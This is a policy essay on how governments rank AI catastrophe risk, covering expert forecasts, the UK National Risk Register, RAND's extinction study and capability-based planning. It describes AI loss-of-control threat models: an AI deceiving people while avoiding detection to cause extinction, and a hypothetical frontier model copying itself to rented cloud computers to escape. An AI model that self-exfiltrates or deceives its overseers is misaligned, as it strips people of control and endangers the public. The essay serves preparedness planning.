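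### A newer panel of AI experts

The tournament's AI forecasts are now old, but the best-known recent survey can't simply replace them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each type of AI risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

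The experts gave 18 of the 24 types at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%, followed by the use of AI in weapons and cyber attacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, but all 24 types stayed at 5% or more.

Those figures are much higher than the tournament's. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's estimate for 2030 is about 60 times the AI experts' 2022 estimate for a catastrophe from AI of any kind. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count an event as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100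 billion in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, would meet their financial threshold. The tournament's threshold is a death toll about 400,000 times as high as Katrina's.

Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas the tournament reported medians. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%, so a few very worried experts can raise a panel's mean a great deal. Their panel may also have attracted worried people, since some members volunteered and all of them rated only their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that specialists in AI risk have no particular record of accurate forecasting.

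The 18 estimates can't be combined into a single probability of disaster because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how far the risks overlap. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event.

The panel did not rate nuclear war or natural pandemics, so its ratings can't show whether AI is the greater danger. They are more useful for deciding which AI risks to prioritize. Experts rated weapons and cyber attacks near the top for severity, and did so again when asked separately about their greatest concerns. They also judged national security to be one of the most exposed sectors.

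### Eight dimensions

A ranking by probability omits much that planners need to know, such as how much warning to expect and whether spending would help. The table compares the six risks on eight dimensions. Entries come from Willis and colleagues unless another source is given in the cell, except for a few commonly known facts such as a missile's flight time. The figures in the first row are only a rough guide because they cover different kinds of event.

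| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Climate change | Supervolcano | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Hadshar: 2.13% to 12% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute: 4% to 8% by 2100 | Hadshar: 1.8% by 2100 | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Once in 15,000 years | Once in 100,000 years for country-sized damage |
| Severity | Worsens other catastrophes; humanity could lose power over its future | Hundreds of millions dead directly, perhaps billions indirectly | Mass illness and death, economic disruption | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Damaged ecosystems, deaths, social instability | Extinction possible from the largest |
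| Trend | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Rising | Rising | Rising | Level or falling | Level or falling |
| Warning time | Gruetzemacher: perhaps too short for a human decision | About half an hour for a long-range missile | Days to months, depending on detection | Decades | Unclear, because monitoring is poor | Years, if telescopes find the object early |
| Adversary | Gruetzemacher: sometimes, and it may be the system itself | A rival state | Only in a deliberate attack | None | None | None |
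| Owner of the source | Egan and colleagues: mostly private companies | Nine governments | Nobody, or a laboratory | Everyone who emits greenhouse gases | Nobody | Nobody |
| Historical record | OpenAI and AISI: contained incidents only | Forecasting Research Institute: two bombings and several near misses | Many natural outbreaks, little on engineered ones | Measured warming, but uncertain tipping points | Geological record with gaps | Geological record and telescope surveys |
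| How far money and policy can help | Saeri and colleagues: might nearly halve the largest risks | Fewer weapons, lower tension, shelters | Safer laboratories, vaccines, faster treatments | Many ways to cut emissions and adapt | No credible prevention; evacuation | Experimental deflection; evacuation |

The most unusual feature of AI risk is that companies own much of the technology behind it. Governments own nuclear weapons and can negotiate over them directly, but an agreement on AI would also have to bind companies. Climate change raises a similar problem, but it leaves decades to pass laws and replace equipment. With AI, the first warning may come after the damage, as it did for OpenAI's staff in the Hugging Face break-in.

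The evidence for the measures in the last row varies widely in quality. Vaccines have a long record and telescopes can find asteroids, while the near-halving of AI risk is only what the Delphi panel expected. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify which precautions the experts should imagine, so each expert may have had a different policy in mind. They also didn't ask what those precautions would cost.

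How much an extra dollar would achieve also depends on how much others have already spent. The tournament's organisers asked participants to divide another $10,000, and the time of 100 more researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe more likely. When asked afterwards to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as the more neglected problem in 2022, but not necessarily the larger one. Interest in AI safety has grown since then, so participants could answer differently now.

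### Whether an AI catastrophe could kill everyone

RAND examined the risk of human extinction again in 2025, in a study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They looked for evidence that would rule out extinction in three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and deliberate heating of the planet with artificial greenhouse gases. According to the Breakthrough Journal, they dismissed the nuclear scenario because there are too few warheads to cause extinction.

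Disease is harder to dismiss, but people are numerous and widely scattered. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Survivors would isolate themselves, so an AI system trying to kill everyone would have to keep finding and reaching them. The heating scenario avoids this problem because nobody could escape the heat, but it would take an enormous industrial effort over a long period, during which people might notice and intervene.

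The study concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded or tricked people into helping while avoiding detection, and could survive without humans to maintain it. No current system could run power stations and chip factories by itself. But the study found no law of nature that would prevent an AI from meeting all four conditions, so it could not rule out extinction. It also could not describe an easy way for an AI to cause it.

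Participants in the tournament reasoned similarly. Sceptics pointed to the logistics of killing everyone and the millions of people who live in remote places, while others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Extinction would probably take a long time and require many visible steps, each of which would give planners a chance to stop it. Most of those steps would also be signs of a lesser catastrophe, such as an unexplained epidemic.

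### Counting the same deaths twice

If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, the deaths belong under both "AI" and "pandemic". Willis and colleagues write that one of AI's most serious consequences is that it amplifies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which their assessment also lists as separate entries. A planner who adds up the entries may count the same deaths twice.

Adding the risk of a catastrophic epidemic to the risk of an AI catastrophe double-counts epidemics that AI helped to cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that each risk is 3% this century and that such epidemics make up a third of each. The chance of either catastrophe is then 5%, not 6%, assuming that no more than one happens. The error grows with the overlap, so if such epidemics made up two thirds of each risk, the total would be 4%.

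Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the risk of catastrophe from any cause, which gives a partial check on whether they counted the same deaths under more than one cause. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other natural events add up to 7.98% by 2100, while their median for all causes was 9.05%. If they had counted many deaths twice, the sum would probably exceed the all-cause median. But the check is weak, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes, and the all-cause forecast may include causes outside the four categories.

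How overlapping risks are classified can also change which one ranks first. Suppose the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear catastrophe included one percentage point for wars started by an AI error, and they had not also counted that point under AI. Moving it to AI would lower the nuclear estimate to 3% and raise the AI estimate from 2.13% to 3.13%, putting AI first even though the underlying risks were unchanged.

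Reports divide the subject differently, and their categories can overlap. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has one chapter on AI in military decision-making and another on weapons of mass destruction, and a nuclear launch after a faulty AI warning would fit in either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that in the Delphi study, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

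Benefits can be counted twice as well. Suppose AI-assisted epidemics would kill 100,000 people on average, safeguards on models would prevent half of the epidemics, and a vaccine programme would halve the deaths in any that still occurred. Either programme alone would save 50,000 lives. Together they would save 75,000, so a government that added the two figures would overstate the total benefit by a third.

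The simplest remedy is to classify catastrophes by what kills people, and to treat AI as something that raises or lowers the chance of each. AI would then have its own row only for disasters that fit nowhere else in the table, chiefly loss of control. The drawback is that the health ministry and the nuclear command might each regard AI as a small part of its work, and nobody would see that the same models were affecting both. A separate total for all catastrophes involving AI would show this, as long as nobody added it to the other totals.

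### Probabilities without a frequency

All the human-caused risks in the table face the objection that their probabilities don't measure anything. The estimate that supereruptions happen once in 15,000 years comes from counting past eruptions. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so a forecast of 2% or 12% only expresses how worried someone is. The spread of opinion supports the objection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thinks it is effectively zero.

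That survey also found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research worried least. Learning about the dangers might make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned might equally choose to read about them. In the second case, their knowledge is weak evidence of who is right.

The record for nuclear war is longer, but it still doesn't rule out a high risk. By the tournament's definition, there had been no nuclear catastrophe in the 77 years since 1945. Some forecasters applied the "rule of three", under which an event that hasn't happened in n years can be assumed, with 95% confidence, to have an annual chance below 3/n. Here the limit is 3/77, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be over 95%.

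Other forecasters counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons, or started from Cold War near misses. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that the choice of starting point could change the estimate tenfold or more. Yet governments spend heavily on nuclear deterrence and defence without an agreed probability of nuclear war. If the lack of a known frequency were a reason to ignore AI, it would also be a reason to ignore nuclear weapons.

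The usual reply is that a government has to set a budget whether or not it estimates the probability. The hypothetical $1 billion programme mentioned earlier breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 1%. An official who rejects it because nobody knows the probability has still made a choice that is right only if the chance is below 1%. Stating the threshold at least lets others ask whether it is reasonable.

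The reply shows that a government can't avoid making a judgement, but it doesn't make any particular forecast more reliable. An official may also reject the programme for fear that it won't work, which implies nothing about the chance of catastrophe. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking what a government must be able to do in many different crises, instead of ranking risks by probability.

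Rough estimates can still settle some decisions. If the most and least worried advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 2%, both should approve the $1 billion programme, so the government doesn't need to decide who is right. If the lower estimate is 0.01%, the disagreement matters, and adding decimal places won't resolve it. The government could then start with the parts of the programme that would be worth funding even without an AI catastrophe.

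## How national risk assessments treat AI

A national risk assessment is a government's ranked list of the emergencies it might face, usually ordered by likelihood and impact. Officials must estimate the likelihood of every entry, including events that have never happened, and governments use the ranking to help decide which emergencies get their own plans. Britain's system is unusually well documented. Since 2008 the government has published a National Risk Register, the public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment.

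### How an emergency gets on to the British list

Each risk belongs to the department that handles the subject day to day. To add a new risk, a department submits a written case, with sources, to a cross-government steering group. These rules appear in undated official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. The guidance seems to come from an earlier edition of the assessment, so some rules may have changed.

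The department then writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible. In the 2026 river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Every department has to use a bad case, so the assessment doesn't compare a mild flood with a severe epidemic.

The UK Government then places the likelihood of each scenario in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. For impact, the responsible department estimates effects such as deaths, evacuations, economic cost, public outrage and lost water supplies, and central officials convert the estimates into a score. Panels of experts challenge the results.

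The two scores place the risk on a chart, and its position affects how officials prepare. Under the older guidance, risks in the red part of the chart are likely to need specific plans, while generic plans cover the milder ones. The 2026 scores give a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. A national power cut has the same impact score but a low likelihood.

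Under the older guidance, departments score only one event at a time. They note which risks share a cause and which would make each other worse, but they don't score the combinations. This method fits AI poorly because one model could contribute to several emergencies in the same week, such as cyber attacks on a hospital and a water company.

### AI as a chronic risk

British planners divide risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-running pressure that erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

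The UK government's descriptions of the danger from AI used to be quite mild. Its 2023 risk register warned of disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, according to BBC News' *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. In July 2025 the government gave AI a fuller entry in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks. It describes trends, possible futures and connections between risks instead of giving probabilities, which the government decided work less well for such lasting and systemic problems. The older guidance had kept some chronic risks, such as modern slavery, in the main assessment, and departments turned each one into a scenario by imagining an increase over a set period.

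The 2025 entry on AI covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud and disinformation, but doesn't mention loss of control. It also warns that frontier models may help people design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, and that an arms race could make international agreement harder.

In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) of the Cabinet Office did not say whether it would. He replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control. In another answer with the same title, the science minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) responded to a question about how the government coordinated preparedness for a loss-of-control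 event across departments. He described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but named no body or procedure for an emergency.

So part of the government has considered loss of control, but not in the document that the UK Government (2025) calls its "single, authoritative articulation" of the most serious acute risks. Parliament can't easily judge the quality of that thinking. In April 2026, four members of Parliament asked the government to release its analysis for managing chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

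The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. Two days later, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its servers.

That break-in was small, but it fits the government's own definition of an acute event because it happened over a few days and staff at two companies had to respond urgently. "Chronic" reasonably describes job losses or a slow decline in trust, but not an incident like this. British planners deal with the same difficulty in climate change by classing the warming trend as chronic and giving floods and heatwaves their own acute entries. They could do the same for AI, but none of the new acute risks they announced for 2026 concerns loss of control.

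The government's older guidance discourages separate entries for events with very similar consequences, since a hospital without power needs a generator whatever caused the power cut. Departments must also show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute risks they are responsible for. The department responsible for the risk of cyber attacks must therefore consider attackers who use AI.

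This covers misuse fairly well. It works less well for loss of control, because a generator does not stop the AI system that caused the power cut. Someone also has to identify the company running the system and have the authority to make that company switch it off. The older guidance allows a new entry when a scenario has consequences that no existing entry covers, and an AI system that keeps adapting while engineers try to restore the power arguably meets that test.

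### The horizon and the floor

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the rules for national risk assessments exclude advanced AI by definition. They write that the British assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. For these rules they cite a 2018 article by the political scientist David Blagden and a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, so both rules need checking against newer documents.

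The time horizon for the UK's national risk assessment has changed more than once. It was five years in 2015, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, and two years in the guidance from the Inquiry. It is now two years for malicious acts and five for all other risks. A loss of control over AI would be unintended, so it should be assessed over five years.

The guidance from the Inquiry also includes the floor of 1 in 100,000. The government's 2026 guide mentions no floor, only a bottom band of "<0.2%", but officials may still use one internally. In one place, the older guidance misstates 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%.

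An attack can also qualify without meeting the probability floor if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable to it. Misuse of AI could be listed this way, but loss of control has no perpetrator, so it has to meet the floor.

To apply the test, officials would need to convert a long-range forecast into a yearly one. Suppose the chance of an event over T years is p, and the yearly chance, r, is constant. The chance of no event in T years is (1 − r)^T, which must equal 1 − p, so r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). For a 0.38% chance over 78 years, r is about 0.0049%, or 1 in 20,500. The table gives the yearly chances for other forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

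| Forecast of harm from AI | Chance over the period | Period | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | 0.38% | 78 years | 1 in 20,500 |
| Extinction by 2100, experts | 3% | 78 years | 1 in 2,600 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | 2.13% | 78 years | 1 in 3,600 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, experts | 12% | 78 years | 1 in 610 |
| Catastrophe by 2030, superforecasters | 0.01% | 8 years | 1 in 80,000 |
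| Catastrophe by 2030, experts | 0.35% | 8 years | 1 in 2,300 |

All six forecasts are above the floor, so based on them, the floor wouldn't keep AI off the list. Even the forecasts for human extinction, in the first two rows, are above it.

A constant yearly chance of catastrophe is a poor assumption for AI. It works for supervolcanoes, which are about as likely to erupt this year as in 2090, but the danger from AI depends on what the systems can do and how widely people use them, and both are changing quickly. The forecasters allowed for this in their estimates. The superforecasters' average yearly chance for the whole period to 2100 is about 22 times their yearly chance up to 2030, and the experts' is nearly four times theirs.

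A test based only on the coming year can therefore include a growing risk too late. Suppose that four fifths of the superforecasters' 0.01% fell in the second half of the eight years. The yearly chance would be 1 in 200,000 for the first four years, and the risk would fail the test. It would then rise to 1 in 50,000 for the next four, and the risk would pass. Officials would have lost four years of possible preparation, even though their forecast was right.

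Even if AI passed the floor, officials using the older guidance could still set the risk aside because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". That objection would be easy to make, since RAND called the risk's likelihood "deeply uncertain". In practice, the chronic label matters most, because officials have no reason to compare AI with the floor as long as they treat it as a chronic risk.

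If AI did get an acute entry, its place on the chart would depend heavily on which event officials chose. At the experts' average rate, extinction has a 0.195% chance over five years, which falls just inside the lowest likelihood band. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed considered much smaller disasters, such as a $100 billion loss. Its five-year estimates for most types of AI risk would put AI in the same band as disease X, near the top of the likelihood scale. The comparison is rough, because Saeri and colleagues counted harm anywhere in the world, while the British register covers harm to Britain and its interests.

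### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The best-known failure of the British system involved pandemics, even though pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note. In 2017 the government's worst case was 750,000 deaths for influenza but only about 100 for other new infectious diseases. COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus rather than an influenza virus, then killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

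The two entries led to different kinds of preparation. Officials expected an influenza pandemic to spread too fast to contain, so they planned mainly to treat the sick and cope with the dead. They had done much less work on mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine, which can slow a disease that spreads in other ways. They also had not anticipated that people could pass on a disease like COVID-19 before they had symptoms.

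The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It blamed heavy reliance on a single scenario, and recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each kind of emergency. The House of Lords committee had reached similar conclusions in 2021. It criticised the secrecy of the process and its focus on discrete events, and wanted more investment in resilience useful in many different emergencies. Both made these criticisms after the pandemic had begun, when the mistake was easier to see, but Blagden had criticised the British approach before it. In a 2018 article, he drew nine lessons from that approach and called the promise of national security risk assessment "flawed".

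The UK Government has accepted part of the criticism. It acknowledges that its worst case for a pandemic was based on influenza, and says it now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is also reviewing how to consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. Meanwhile, the 2026 entry for disease X assumes that up to half the population falls ill, the same share as in the old influenza scenario.

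A pandemic was on the list throughout, so neither the horizon nor the floor caused the failure over COVID-19. An acute entry for AI could fail in the same way. If officials wrote their single scenario around a model that copies itself to outside computers, they might plan to trace and shut down the copies. That plan would not have helped with the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship, where people believed a chatbot's answer and there were no copies to shut down.

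### Why governments keep the method

Scoring every risk on the same scale helps a government set priorities. It can't prepare equally for 95 emergencies, and without a ranking, ministers might spend money on whichever one was last in the news. A common scale also makes it harder for a department to exaggerate its own problem, because experts and other departments can compare its estimates with those for other risks.

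The method also makes a named department responsible for each risk, and that department has to make sure that somebody plans for it. After a disaster, investigators can compare what happened with what the department wrote down beforehand. The Inquiry could identify the mistake over influenza partly because officials had recorded their scenario. The public register currently contains no comparable scenario or score for a national emergency caused by an AI system.

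These are good reasons to keep the assessment, but they don't justify a single scenario or a one-year floor. The government already supplements the ranking with its National Capabilities Assessment, which tests what the state can do in a crisis.

### What other governments do

The United States has gone further than Britain in requiring officials to consider unlikely dangers. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks, with estimates covering 30 years and a list of possible threats that includes very unlikely ones. The threats named in the act are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies.

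RAND's 2024 assessment was the main public result. The American list includes AI because it covers a longer period, but it gives no probability for an AI catastrophe. The law also requires a new report only every ten years, which may be often enough for asteroids but is too slow for AI. What RAND wrote about responding to an AI disaster was out of date within a year. British officials update their assessment on a rolling basis, which suits such a fast-changing technology much better.

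The Act also calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test it. The strategy would be useful after an AI disaster even if nobody had foreseen its cause.

The European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 covers all kinds of emergency and promised a first EU-wide assessment of risks and threats by the end of 2026. But much of the assessment of the most capable AI models falls to their developers, because the AI Act requires them to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". These companies are poorly placed to judge whether a country's hospitals could cope if the developers' safeguards failed.

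China revised its national emergency response plan in February 2025, and the new version mentions AI among the risks that authorities should monitor. This links AI to emergency planning more directly than Britain's "chronic risk" label does, but the mention is brief and the plan is a general one. The Chinese term it uses, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so it is unclear whether officials are thinking of accidents, attacks or both. The mention also doesn't show how likely they consider an AI disaster or how high they would rank one.

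The 2020 edition of Switzerland's national risk assessment covered 44 hazards, but AI was not one of them. The highest risks included a long electricity shortage and an influenza pandemic. Swiss officials estimate how often accidents and natural hazards will happen, but for deliberate acts they judge only how plausible the scenario is, because an attacker's decisions have no reliable frequency. They could therefore include an attack using AI without inventing a probability. Loss of control over an AI system would be harder to place, because it isn't a deliberate act and has no measurable frequency.

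## Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

Officials need a probability for an AI catastrophe to rank it beside floods and epidemics, but experts can't agree on the figure or on how to calculate it. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. Capability-based planning avoids the problem by having officials imagine many different crises, without deciding which is most likely, and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each.

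The approach can work well because different crises often call for the same response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government expects one of ten equally likely and equally harmful AI crises. It could write a detailed plan for one of them, which would prevent 80% of the damage in that crisis and none in the other nine. Or it could train a team to trace and shut down computers quickly, which would prevent 30% of the damage in seven of the ten. The plan would prevent 8% of the expected damage, and the team would prevent 21%.

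The plan is the better choice only if the crisis it was made for has more than about a 29% chance of being the one that happens. Officials can often judge whether they are that confident without agreeing on a forecast. But general capabilities are worth buying only if they work reasonably well. If the team prevented only 10% of the damage in each of the seven crises, the plan would be better even if every crisis were equally likely, preventing an average of 8% of the damage compared with the team's 7%.

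### Origins in defence planning

For nearly four decades, American defence planners designed forces around one or two detailed war scenarios. RAND's Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), traces the practice to Robert McNamara's time as defence secretary in the 1960s. Planners assumed that forces able to meet the largest threat could cope with the others. Davis calls this a "trick" that worked because the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing for it required some of every kind of force.

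After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for wars against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed each country would have larger forces than seemed likely. Planners came to treat these examples as the wars that would happen.

Davis, who wrote for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted capabilities that would suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances. He still wanted planners to consider threats, since nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against an abstract possibility. He thought the mistake was relying on very few "point scenarios", each with a fixed enemy and a fixed amount of warning. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) identifies the same mistake. Davis also insisted on a limited budget, so that governments would have to choose what to prepare for instead of preparing for everything conceivable.

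One of his examples is a requirement to halt an invading army within 100 kilometres. Planners vary the army's speed and size, the number of aircraft available and the time needed to deal with air defences to see when the defence fails. An army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so help that arrives on the third day is usually too late, whoever is invading. The requirement doesn't specify whether to use stealth aircraft or long-range missiles. Officials could set a similar requirement for AI, such as being able to stop a model running on computers the government doesn't own.

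### Robust decision making

Other RAND researchers developed a more mathematical approach to the same problem. In the early 1990s, Robert Lempert was working on climate change and Steven Popper on Eastern Europe's move to market economies, according to an article they wrote. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could help a government prepare for the next war rather than the last.

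In robust decision making, people propose a strategy, a computer tests it against a vast range of possible futures, and the people revise it and try again. The aim is a strategy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve long-term interests, instead of what the future will bring.

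A robust plan costs money even if the danger it guards against never arrives. Suppose that a country without precautions against AI loses nothing if progress slows but $100 billion if it speeds up. With precautions, its total cost is $20 billion in the first case and $30 billion in the second. The precautions are cheaper on average only if the chance that progress speeds up is above about 22%. If every adviser puts that chance at 5%, the government should do nothing, but if some say 5% and others say 50%, the precautions look better because they limit the worst loss to $30 billion.

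A government can reduce that drawback by letting a policy change with events. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

### Fifteen American scenarios

The United States has used capability-based planning for domestic emergencies since the 2000s. The Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, used them to identify the capabilities the country would need, and published the result in 2007 as the Target Capabilities List.

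Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If officials rank capabilities by how many scenarios call for them, a capability useful only against terrorists can score as high as 12, while one useful only in natural disasters can score no more than three. This bias affects police work more than hospital beds, which both kinds of emergency require. Mengesha and colleagues add that the fixed scenarios were still shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

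### A method for AI

Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce have adapted this kind of planning to AI. They begin with four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological harm, and cyber harm. For each class, they choose three ways a crisis could vary, each with two possible values.

| Class | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
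| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or widespread | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has improved itself or has not |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The actor is authorised to use the AI this way or is not | The AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological harm | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Concentrated or widespread |
| Cyber harm | Intended or not | Concentrated or widespread | Alone or with human approval |

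Three two-way choices give eight combinations for each class. The team looks for a published scenario to fit each combination, choosing the most severe if several fit. Four classes should therefore produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The classes leave out accidents and escalation in military use of AI. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, has no obvious place in the table. A defence ministry would need to add a fifth class for such cases.

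The next step is to list capabilities. Each one combines a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power" or with "models". The team lists 65, and then judges each capability against each scenario. Three of the judgements are yes-or-no "gates":

- Applicable (A): the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- Deployable (D): a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
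- Necessary (N): nothing else could realistically replace it, so the response fails without it.

Raters score the other two from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from no noticeable difference to a change in the course of the crisis. Side effects (X) run from money and effort alone to severe harm, meaning harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Raters write down their reasons before scoring.

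A government can then apply whatever decision rule suits its priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing serious damage. For a capability c and scenarios s, the score is:

R(c) = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". A capability that meets all three conditions in 14 of 28 scenarios scores 14, or 50%. Other rules count only capabilities that change the course of a crisis (E = 3), or only those that nothing can replace (N = 1).

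The name "no-regret" is too generous for this rule, because the lowest score for side effects allows any amount of spending, so a very expensive capability can still get a perfect score. The formula also ignores D, so a capability that a government could improvise in an afternoon counts as much as one that takes five years to build. Officials deciding what to prepare should look first at high-scoring capabilities that they couldn't improvise.

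### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues mention a crisis in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose this happens on a Monday and nobody notices until Tuesday, when the developer discovers the escape and tells the British government. On Wednesday the developer traces the copies to a cloud company in Britain. By Saturday, more copies are running at a cloud company abroad.

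The developer or the cloud company would probably detect the escape first, since they can see activity on their own machines. Tuesday may be optimistic, because OpenAI took four days to link the announced break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

It is less clear who would lead the response. In Britain, the department responsible for a risk also leads the response to it. The energy department, for example, would lead on a national power cut from assessment to recovery, a minister told Parliament in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Cabinet Office also has an internal plan for each risk it classes as catastrophic, with rough thresholds for taking charge itself, according to the UK Government. The science department seems the natural lead for an escaped AI model, but its minister named no responsible body when Parliament asked.

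To stop the copies, the government would need access to the cloud company's records and the power to make it switch machines off. Ministers might try emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but those would not bind the company abroad.

The method also sets when raters judge each capability. They go through the crisis in order and stop at the first point when there is a need, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. An order to switch off the machines fails this test on Monday because the government does not yet know to act, and on Tuesday because nobody knows where the copies are. It passes on Wednesday, so raters judge its effectiveness then. For the "deployable" gate, they ask whether the government could have improvised the power before Saturday, when the power becomes much less useful.

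The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the pilot.

| Capability | A | D | N | E | X | Counts as no-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the copies on rented computers | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Put one body in charge and bring in the companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Order cloud companies to switch off particular machines | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
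| Shut down whole data centres | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 | No |
| Distribute vaccines | No | – | – | – | – | No |

Closing whole data centres might stop the copies, but it would also cut off hospitals and shops unconnected to the escape. Preparing the first and third capabilities matters most, because the response depends on them and the government couldn't improvise them by Saturday.

### What the pilot found

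Mengesha and colleagues have themselves rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say they treat the results as tentative. Any capability that ranked first did so only among those 13, and nobody knows how the other 52 would have ranked.

Two forms of coordination, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. The team suggests that a government could therefore start on coordination before it settles how much risk it will accept. However, almost any crisis calls for coordination, so it is bound to rank high under a rule that counts scenarios. When the team counted only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, bringing institutions together qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share under that rule.

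The pilot also suggests that governments are least ready for loss of control. The team measured the gap between what each class required and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological harm and 36% for cyber harm, where existing institutions can handle part of the response.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready. Taken literally, this requirement would make partial preparation almost worthless.

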